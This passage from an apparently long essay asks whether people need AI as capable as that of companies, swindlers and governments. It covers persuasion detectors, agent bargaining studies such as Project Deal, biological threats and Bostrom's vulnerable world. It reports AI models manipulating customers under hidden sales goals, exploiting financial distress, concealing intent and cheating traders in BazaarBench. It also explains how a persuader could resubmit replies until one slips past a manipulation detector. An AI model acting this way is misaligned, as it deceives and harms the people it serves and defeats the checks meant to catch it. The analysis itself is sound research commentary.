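Another option is to train people. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model being trained. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose the replies that earn the most reward. Afterwards, players chatted with an AI that asked for a charity donation, begged for money without naming a specific cause, or recommended a hotel.

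The players' odds of giving in were 42% lower than those of people who had watched a video about the history of AI. If half the video watchers had given in, about 37% of the players would have. With 274 participants, the result was only just statistically significant, and no real money changed hands. The players scored higher on AI literacy, but their scores didn't explain their resistance, so it isn't clear why the game worked. It also isn't clear how long its effect would last.

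A well-chosen request can also counter a biased assistant. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models act as booking assistants for a site with sponsored airlines. The models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative in 46.9% of trials. When the user's message asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell to 1.0%. But users have to know to ask this way, and they have to tell the assistant how to choose, which is harder for pensions than for flights.

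The same models promoted payday lenders to people in financial distress in 95.8% of trials, and two older OpenAI models did so every time. Someone who urgently needs money is unlikely to ask for a comparison table. Maier and colleagues think only the safety training developers give their models can help in such cases.

### How persuaders may adapt

Companies and swindlers will change their methods once detectors become common, but simple disguises don't seem to help much. When another model reworded the replies, even with the most telltale phrases removed, Jiang and colleagues' AUROC for separating exploitation from selling fell by only one to three percentage points.

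Hiding an attempt at persuasion weakens it. Open-weight models pushed the company's option in 54.1% of replies when they were given a goal, but in only 26.2% when they were also told to hide it. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots also sold fewer sponsored books when they hid their intent. Even a mediocre detector might therefore do some good by making persuaders hold back. It wouldn't stop every abuse, since the open-weight models exploited money worries about as much when they were told to hide their goal as when they weren't.

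A persuader who has a copy of the detector can test replies on it before sending them. If a detector catches 83% of manipulative replies and the persuader writes 12 versions of each, there is an 89% chance that at least one version gets through, assuming the detector's mistakes are independent. This takes more computing power but not a better model. Keeping the detector secret would make such testing harder, but people could then no longer run it on their own devices and would have to send their private conversations to whoever operates it.

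Omission is the hardest method of persuasion to detect. An adviser who tells the truth about one pension and says little about a better one may write nothing suspicious. To notice the omission, a protective AI has to know about pensions or look up the alternatives. Omission therefore gives people more reason than any other method of persuasion to want a highly capable AI of their own. That AI would need to be good at researching pensions, but it wouldn't need to be as persuasive as the adviser.

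### Models that refuse

People need less protection if the persuading model refuses to manipulate them, but models differ greatly in how readily they refuse. The table shows how often some of the models Jiang and colleagues tested pushed the company's option.

| Model | No goal | Company goal | Company goal and points for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open-weight models, average | 13.9% | 54.1% | 69.3% |
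| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.9% | 88.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.2% | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

GPT-6.1 Sol rarely pushed an option it wouldn't have recommended anyway. GPT-5.4 mini sometimes did, but was less likely to exploit customers who said they were short of money than those who said they weren't. In one case, it advised a customer with little money not to pay the $120 seat fee the airline had told it to sell. The Gemini results show that a recent model from a leading developer can still manipulate readily, so the difference probably comes from how developers train their models.

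Refusal protects everyone who talks to the model, including people who have no AI of their own and suspect nothing. But a company can get around this by picking a more compliant model, and 14 of the 15 models would have been compliant enough. A swindler can also retrain an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses.

It is also unclear how far a model's refusal extends. Jiang and colleagues tested only goals that went against the model's own advice to a customer. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra, a slightly older OpenAI model, campaigned for policies as instructed without revealing its aim. A model that refuses to exploit a customer's money worries may still argue one side of a political question while appearing neutral.

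## Bargaining through AI agents of unequal strength

People can have an AI agent negotiate for them instead of facing a company's AI themselves. Relative capability then affects the outcome more directly than in most other contests, because any improvement in price for one side is a loss for the other. If a buyer would pay up to $100 for a bicycle and its owner would accept as little as $60, they are bargaining over how to split a gain of $40.

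Terms other than price can increase the total gain from a deal. A tenant who plans to stay for years and a landlord who hates looking for new tenants may both prefer a long lease. Agents still often miss such opportunities. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) scored agents mainly on how much their deals benefited both sides together, and the best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.3 out of 100. Better AI for everyone could therefore improve many deals, though it can't give both sides a better price.

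### Project Deal

The best evidence from real trades comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees.

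Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned about the difference only at the end, when they exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets. Its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

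The researchers compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each effect was about a fifth of the median price of $12, or an eighth of the mean price of $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

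The two price effects nearly cancel out. If they are additive, two people who both move from Haiku to Opus will trade at a price only 23 cents higher than before. On price, at least, a better agent is an advantage only while the other side doesn't have one.

Opus sellers averaged $24.18 when the buyer's agent was Haiku and $18.63 when it was also Opus. The $5.55 gap probably overstates how much a weak agent costs a buyer, because the two averages cover different mixes of items. The same-item comparison suggests the cost is less than half that.

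People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, which would give them little reason to replace it. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance.

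The sample was small, and the participants were all volunteers who worked for the company that made both models and were trading mostly cheap goods with colleagues. The price comparison includes only completed deals, so it may exaggerate the effect if Opus was better at spotting good opportunities. No one was trying very hard to exploit anyone else, whereas a company's sales agent might.

### Does the more capable model always win?

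Simulations had already suggested that weak agents lose money. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, and had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, bargain over a sample of them. Each buyer had a budget, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

Deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, served as the baseline. When GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model replaced the buyer, it paid 1–2% more, which is up to $600 on a $30,000 car. When one of them replaced the seller, it took in 7–14% less. People with weak agents may therefore lose more when selling a home than when buying one, though this difference could come from how the simulation gave out information.

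The gaps were wider in Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues' *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which reports 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2024 and 2025. Buyers using o3 kept 47% of the gain on average, compared with 24% for those using Gemini 2.5 Flash. o3 also closed more deals than any other model, even though it bargained hard. As a seller, it opened by asking about three times its cost and then lowered its price.

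Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over wholesale contracts, using nine models that included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. When both models came from the same company, the stronger one did better. For example, the smaller GPT-5-mini kept 35% of the gain when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 kept 52% when it was the buyer.

General capability was a poor guide to how well models from different companies bargained. Qwen3-Max was about as good as its rivals at finding efficient contracts when it bargained with itself. But when selling to the other two flagship models, it kept only 27% of the gain, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. Someone who picks an agent by its scores on general tests may end up with a poor negotiator.

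Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, go further and conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but their evidence is too thin to support this. They tested four small OpenAI models, each only against itself, so they never matched a better model against a worse one. The models did bargain crudely. When a house was worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller, people typically settled at $230,000, while two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain.

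Companies can also train a model specifically to bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to maximise its own profit. When it sold to an untrained copy of itself, prices rose by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method. With the more effective method, buyers on average paid more than the item was worth to them. The trained sellers also became less honest. Both sides started with the same model, so equal access to it did not protect the buyer.

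None of these studies included a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, and the gaps could now be wider or narrower.

### Avoiding the worst mistakes

An agent that spends money its owner doesn't have is a more serious problem than one that loses a few per cent to a better negotiator. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget about 12% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 6%, while the other seven models stayed below 5%. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. Others kept haggling after the seller named a final price, until they ran out of rounds. Agents also bargained less hard when they had larger budgets.

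An agent needs to be competent, but not the best, to avoid agreeing to a contract that loses money. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the three weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for mid-sized models such as GPT-5-mini and zero for flagship models.

A strong opponent can still push a fairly capable agent into a bad deal. Bergemann and colleagues included cases in which no price suited both sides, so the agents should have walked away. GPT-4.1 sellers facing an o3 buyer agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of these cases. Ordinary software could prevent such losses by blocking any deal below the seller's minimum price. Similarly, a payment card with a spending limit blocks purchases over that limit, however weak the agent is.

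### Why equal agents can still reach unequal deals

Two copies of the same model don't necessarily split the gain evenly.

| Model on both sides | Buyer's share of the gain | Study |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32% | Bergemann and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | Liang and Xu |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | Bergemann and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | Liang and Xu |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | Liang and Xu |

These differences come from the rules of each simulation and from how each model tends to behave as a buyer or seller. If every landlord and tenant used the same model and it favoured landlords, tenants would pay more even though their AI was as capable as their landlords'.

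Having a good alternative can matter more than having a better agent. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $2,000 a month for a flat and the landlord would accept $1,600. Equally good agents might agree on $1,800. A better agent that won the tenant 60% of the $400 between those limits would bring the rent down to $1,760. But if the tenant could rent an equally good flat elsewhere for $1,750, they would pay at most $1,750 for this one, and an even split would bring the rent to $1,675. Even a weaker agent that won the tenant only 40% of the remaining $150 range would get the flat for $1,690.

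A modest agent can improve a person's alternatives by contacting fifty landlords in an afternoon. But it also has to use those alternatives in the negotiation, and the small models in Shah and colleagues' study did this badly. GPT-4.1-nano agents settled at $235,000, the most the buyer could pay, whether the seller or the buyer had better alternatives and less time pressure.

**Patience** has a similar effect. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns to make offers, and each round of delay makes the deal worth less to them. Suppose the deal keeps a fraction *f* of its value per round for the side that makes the first offer and a fraction *s* for the other side. The first side's share of the gain is then

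(1 − *s*) / (1 − *fs*)

If both fractions are 0.9, the first side gets 53%. If the first side is in a hurry and its fraction is only 0.4, it gets 16%, however capable its agent is.

Liang and Xu told their agents how patient each side was. Buyers kept 71% of the gain when they were much more patient than the seller, and 40% when the seller was much more patient. Theory predicted 91% and 13%, so being impatient reduced a side's share less than expected. The experiment's main factors explained only 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

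People can tell an agent to bargain as if they had plenty of time, which is free and doesn't require a better model. But the other side can do the same, and a large company is more likely to actually be able to wait.

**Knowing the other side's limit** hurt bargainers in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' tests of five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When two copies of a model bargained and only one knew the other's limit, the uninformed side got between 58% and 70% of the gain. It opened with bold offers, while the informed side made softer ones and gave more ground. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that agents who knew what the other side wanted understood it well but didn't reliably get better deals.

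This weakness may not last, because a company that knows what thousands of earlier customers paid has good reason to train its agent to use that knowledge.

Sellers also know more than buyers about the goods. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents and tested five models by giving each one control of 20 agents. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals these agents made as sellers went through even though the item was missing or in worse condition than they had said. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, this share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. The agents' average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling things they had never had.

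However capable a buyer's agent is, it can't check what the seller actually has. All five models also tried to promise one item to several buyers without being told to cheat, partly because the simulated marketplace didn't reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer. A real marketplace could reserve items and hold the payment until the buyer has checked the goods, which would protect every buyer, whatever agent they used.

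### A duty of loyalty

A strong agent doesn't help a person if it works for somebody else. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) argues that general-purpose assistants make poor salespeople and that this is probably good for buyers. He searched for certain phrases in 279 chatbot replies to apparent purchase requests. Of these, 63 contained wording that recommended something, but none contained wording that moved the customer towards a transaction, such as "add to cart". This method doesn't measure whether the advice was good, and many of the replies came from models as old as GPT-3.5.

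Tannenbaum also gave GPT-5-nano five invented shopping problems. The model proposed a next step in two of them as a general assistant and in all five as a sales representative, but in each role it clearly chose the right product only three times. Five cases are too few to show much, and Tannenbaum's company has a commercial interest in the subject because it monitors how brands appear in AI answers. Still, the result is consistent with the much larger tests of company assistants with hidden sales goals.

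A legal duty of loyalty would require an agent's provider to put the user's interests first, much as lawyers must for their clients. It could ban secret commissions from sellers and stop the provider from telling them the user's budget. This would help people whose agent is capable but disloyal, like the shoppers whose chatbot promoted sponsored books, but not people whose loyal agent is weaker than the other side's.

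Loyalty also needs limits, because the agents in BazaarBench that cheated other traders earned more for their owners. American lawyers must be loyal to their clients but may not knowingly lie to the other side about important facts, though the rules allow some bluffing about price. A similar rule for agents would protect the people they deal with.

### Posted prices, joint bargaining and disclosure

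Posted prices avoid bargaining between agents. Bergemann and colleagues describe successful bargaining by sellers as a form of price discrimination, in which the seller finds out how much each buyer will pay and charges accordingly. In their tournament, sellers using o3 took 88% of the gain when the buyer used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% when the buyer also used o3.

Suppose an item costs the seller $100 and is worth $200 to each of two shoppers. At those rates, the shopper with the weaker agent would pay $188 and the other $168. A single posted price of $178 would give the seller the same revenue, and neither shopper would need an agent. The shopper with the stronger agent would pay $10 more, so people who are good at haggling may not welcome posted prices.

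Haggling can also produce unfair prices for reasons unrelated to skill. In a 1995 study of Chicago car dealers, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent in testers who all followed the same script, and the dealers still offered white men better prices than women or Black men. Posted prices avoid haggling, but they offer little protection when there is only one seller or when a website shows each visitor a different price. They work best where people can compare several sellers, which even a weak agent can do.

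Collective bargaining helps when people face the same powerful actor. A landlord can replace one tenant who refuses a rent increase much more easily than three hundred, so tenants gain leverage by negotiating together. They can also share the cost of one excellent agent and a lawyer to check its work. But groups are hard to organise, and their members may want different things. Competition law can also stop independent businesses, such as freelance drivers, from agreeing on prices.

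If people were told which model represents them, they would know what the participants in Project Deal failed to notice. The model's name alone would be of limited use, given how badly Qwen3-Max did as a seller. Results from standard bargaining tests, or a record of what other people paid, would be more useful. Providers should give this information only to the agent's user, because a seller who knows that a buyer has a weak negotiator can ask for a higher price.

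### A good enough agent for everyone

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) discusses guaranteeing everyone an agent of sufficient quality, perhaps through a public service, even if others can use better agents or more of them. Liang and Xu's figures support such a minimum, since a mid-sized model avoided nearly all loss-making contracts. Sharp and colleagues also warn that existing law is poorly suited to helping people who lose through many small disadvantages rather than a single clear wrong. A government that relied on one supplier for these agents could find it hard to switch.

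Others have proposed credentials that would let agents deal only with agents of similar capability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions this idea but warns that the problem won't be easy to solve. Matching might work between strangers buying and selling furniture. It is less promising against an insurer, which could refuse to use a weaker agent when a customer has nowhere else to go. Even if the two agents were equally capable, the insurer would still have more information and more time.

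The case for a comparable agent is strongest in large, one-off negotiations, such as those over a salary, a house sale or a divorce settlement. People in these negotiations can seldom rely on a posted price or join a group that bargains for them, and a difference of a few per cent can be worth thousands of dollars. A person could hire a very capable agent for these few occasions and use a cheaper one the rest of the time.

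## Biological threats, where defence is slower than attack

A capable AI agent can't do much to protect its owner from an epidemic. If someone released a dangerous new pathogen, people with AI as good as the attacker's could still fall ill, because the pathogen would spread while they waited for a vaccine. In a passage that the blog The Course Correct quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology". This asymmetry is the strongest reason to doubt that comparably capable AI is enough to keep people safe.

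### A million-fold in 100 days

If infections double every five days, as COVID-19 infections did in some countries in early 2020, each infection becomes about 4,000 in 60 days (12 doublings) and about a million in 100 days (20 doublings). At that rate, a single case would grow to more than the world's population in 165 days (33 doublings). Real epidemics slow down before that, as people stay at home or become immune.

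Vaccines against COVID-19 arrived faster than those against any earlier new disease. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later.

| Step | What happened with COVID-19 | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Moderna settled on its design within two days of seeing the sequence | Very little for a familiar kind of virus, more for an unfamiliar one |
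| Testing | The first volunteer had a dose on 16 March, and the first results on protection came on 9 November | Planning the trial and analysing the data |
| Manufacture | Factories made more than ten billion doses by the end of 2021 | Finding cheaper and faster processes |
| Delivery | Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021 | Planning stocks and transport |

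Moderna's design took less than 1% of the 326 days, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved almost no time. Testing took much longer, and a better AI can't make immune systems respond sooner. Pfizer's trial gave half of its roughly 43,000 volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, in two injections three weeks apart, and then had to wait for enough of them to catch COVID-19. The main result was based on 170 cases, eight of them in the vaccinated group.

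The design was quick because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. They had no such head start on HIV, and four decades of work have not produced a vaccine. AI could save much more time on a pathogen like HIV.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, proposed a goal of having a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new threat, and the G7 countries backed it in 2021. The plan is to do much of the work in advance, for instance by developing prototype vaccines for each dangerous family of viruses. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that meeting the goal for COVID-19 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths. But an outbreak that doubles every five days can still grow a million-fold in 100 days, and most people would get their dose some time after that, so other measures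 have to slow the spread in the meantime.

### What AI has shortened so far

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported in November 2026 that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. For each of the five targets tried, laboratory tests found evidence that some of the proteins bound to the target. A protein that binds to part of a virus might become the basis of a treatment or a diagnostic test.

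Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview 24 to 48 hours per target to design proteins that bind to 16 targets, with no human input into any design decision. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins. Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. This is impressive for two days' work, but a protein that binds to its target in a laboratory needs much more work before it could protect a patient.

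AI is also starting to run experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory, built with Ginkgo Bioworks, that cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments on DNA. People still had to build it, prepare its chemicals, restock it and deal with some equipment failures. Turner warns that such laboratories make both useful and dangerous research easier, so they won't necessarily help defenders more than attackers.

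### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if mass destruction became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

In his main example, Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had been easy to build. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Bostrom's scenario, it required only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not have warned other physicists without spreading the secret, and they would have worked it out eventually anyway. Governments could have tried to confiscate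 all the glass, but extortionists, fanatics and curious people would still have destroyed many cities.

The hypothesis is that technological development, if it continues, will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

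- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

A single successful biological attack could be enough to destroy civilisation. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

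Giving everyone equal capability would make such a world more dangerous, because a target rarely survives a hundred independent attackers. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, there would be about 8,000 of them. Bostrom suggests that reforming half of them might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, since nobody knows whether a disaster would take thousands of attackers or just one.

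He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### How much AI helps untrained people

Whether biology is moving towards Bostrom's scenario depends partly on whether AI lets beginners do what only experts could do before. AI has outperformed most experts on written questions for some time. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI.

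Beginners can use much of this knowledge, at least in tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than the people using them, which suggests that people weren't using them as effectively as they could.

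The results in a real laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without teaching on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus, and a randomly chosen half could use frontier models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the main tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

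Only nine people finished, too few to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that needed no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans therefore disagree with some readers' conclusion that the trial is evidence that hands-on skill is a strong barrier because no chatbot can teach it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from the research organisation SecureBio,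 goes further and argues that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks or months. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. But expert judgement still takes years to develop, and the trial's low completion rate in both groups shows that eight weeks of unsupervised practice is seldom enough.

Other evidence is mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a trial in which 527 teams played attackers. AI's help was below the study's threshold for concern overall, and biology was the least worrying of the areas it covered. But SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this mid-2026 model beat every earlier model on three of four tests of biological knowledge.

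The laboratory trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners competent virologists, but it is poor evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or about people who already have some training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

Even if AI greatly improved people's laboratory skills, the danger wouldn't rise by the same amount, because attackers face other obstacles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

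### Watching everyone

Bostrom concludes that most ways of protecting a vulnerable world are inadequate. Secrets leak, and threats don't deter people who accept their own destruction. He therefore considers policing that could stop almost any attempt before it succeeded. In an imaginary "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be over $1 trillion, which Bostrom puts at less than 1% of the world's output. He thinks some threats would also require strong global governance, because one negligent state could endanger all the others.

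Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system. He warns that despots could use it to prevent rebellion, and majorities could use it to suppress unpopular ways of life. A world government controlled by a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning an attack, and the system flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about eight million innocent people, roughly a thousand for each plotter. Officers could clear most of them after investigating further, but someone learning ordinary biology may look much like someone preparing an attack.

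Surveillance might also create more attackers. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism radicalises some of the people who would want to destroy civilisation, so expanding police powers could produce more of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel isn't evidence of how common such people are, but the possibility of radicalisation weakens the case for surveillance. Ćirković would rather map future technologies to find the dangerous ones. His map could be useful, but it would raise Szilard's problem again by also showing attackers where to look.

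Surveillance of citizens would also not restrain the government that carries it out. The Soviet Union kept its people under close surveillance while secretly running a huge biological weapons programme, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972. In a 2018 reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson was also sceptical of relying too heavily on governance.

Bostrom suggests milder measures for biology, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could also supply DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures would intrude on far fewer people, but would work only while attackers still needed something scarce.

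### Masks, clean air and early warning

By Bostrom's definition, a vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable. Some protection against airborne diseases is already affordable. That protection doesn't have to be perfect, because a small reduction in spread compounds with every round of infection.

| Share of transmission prevented | New infections per original case after 100 days |
|---|---|
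| None | About 1,000,000 |
| 10% | About 127,000 |
| 25% | About 3,300 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.01 |

Masks could supply a good part of this. If a mask stops only 30% of the virus, and both people in a conversation wear one, 49% gets through. In this example, that would be just enough to stop the outbreak growing. An N95 respirator, which costs around a dollar, filters at least 95% of test particles if it fits tightly. Reusable respirators cost about $30 each, so stockpiling one for every American would cost about $10 billion. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024.

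Trials show smaller benefits than these figures suggest, mainly because many people don't wear masks. In a trial of 600 villages in Bangladesh, free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 11% in villages that received surgical masks, and cloth masks had no clear effect. A 2023 Cochrane review, which pooled trials of masks against several respiratory illnesses, found with moderate confidence that wearing them in the community made little or no difference, though many people in the trials didn't wear them as asked. More people might wear masks against a much deadlier disease, but nobody can test that in advance.

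**Air cleaning** works without anyone having to remember to do anything. If fresh air replaces the air in a classroom twice an hour, adding a filter that cleans another four roomfuls an hour reduces the amount of virus in the air to about a third of its former level. A portable filter that costs $200 comes to $8 a child in a class of 25, although a large room may need two or three. A study of more than 10,000 Italian classrooms found at least 74% fewer infections among students in classrooms with mechanical ventilation. But schools with ventilation may have differed in other ways, and a small randomised trial of air purifiers in Australian care homes found no clear overall benefit.

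**Early detection** makes every other defence more effective. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 30 days sooner means 64 times fewer infections when the response begins. Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed sequencing genetic material from patients at about 30% of American emergency departments. They estimated that this would probably detect a new virus similar to the one that causes COVID-19 after about 79 infections, and would cost $400–800 million a year, or one or two dollars per American. AI could help identify unfamiliar sequences. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina expects AI to change how public-health agencies build such systems.

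These measures have limits. Cleaner air does nothing against a disease that spreads through food or mosquitoes. Measles, which infects at least 12 people per case where nobody is immune, would keep spreading unless the measures stopped about 92% of transmission. Protection that covers only one side can also tempt an attacker. The Course Correct describes a hypothetical country that has never used its biological weapons because the disease would come back across the border, until a neighbour builds a wall that keeps the disease out. Sharing masks and detection systems widely would make such an attack less likely.

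Even so, cheap protections offer a much better return than watching everyone on Earth. They work whether or not the attacker had AI, and they also work against natural epidemics, which are certain to happen.

### What a person's own AI could add

In 2020 a group of American scientists called RaDVaC published a recipe for a nasal COVID-19 vaccine and took the vaccine themselves, months before any was on sale. They had no large trial, so nobody could tell whether it protected them. A person whose AI could design vaccines as well as any company's would still need a large trial to learn whether a vaccine worked, and someone to manufacture it safely. Their own immunity would also do little to slow the epidemic.

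During an outbreak, a personal AI could still help its owner find a respirator that fits, choose a filter for the bedroom, recognise symptoms and understand official advice in their own language. None of this requires a frontier model, and a good leaflet would cover much of it. Someone who can work at home with a respirator and clean air is fairly safe even if their neighbours take no precautions, but the safety of a nurse or a bus driver depends on what employers and building owners do.

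Detection networks, trials, factories and stockpiles all require institutions. Vaccine design is what Hirshleifer calls a best-shot task, because one excellent design can protect everybody. Vaccine developers therefore have much more use for the strongest AI models than people waiting for a dose do. Governments also have to pay for trial sites and spare factories before an outbreak, when few voters are asking for them.

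## Checking governments and AI companies

Detecting diseases and making vaccines takes governments and large companies, but people may also need protection from those institutions. The strongest argument for parity is that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, workers and taxpayers. Anyone with sole control of AI that can do these people's jobs may no longer need their cooperation.

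In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens got in the soldiers' way, many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and within about three hours 190 members had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it credited the citizens' resistance and the half-hearted way soldiers and police had obeyed. If Yoon had sent obedient machines instead of soldiers, they might have kept the members out.

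### How people could lose their leverage

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, explain the danger through incentives:

1. Governments and companies invest in people who bring them taxes or profits, or who can threaten their power.
2. Once AI does most work more cheaply than people, companies can make profits while employing few of them.
3. Governments then get their revenue mainly from AI companies and the businesses that use AI.
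4. Schools and safety nets no longer pay for themselves, and a state that keeps them may fall behind its rivals.
5. People without wages have little to bargain with, and depend on the charity of whoever controls the AI.

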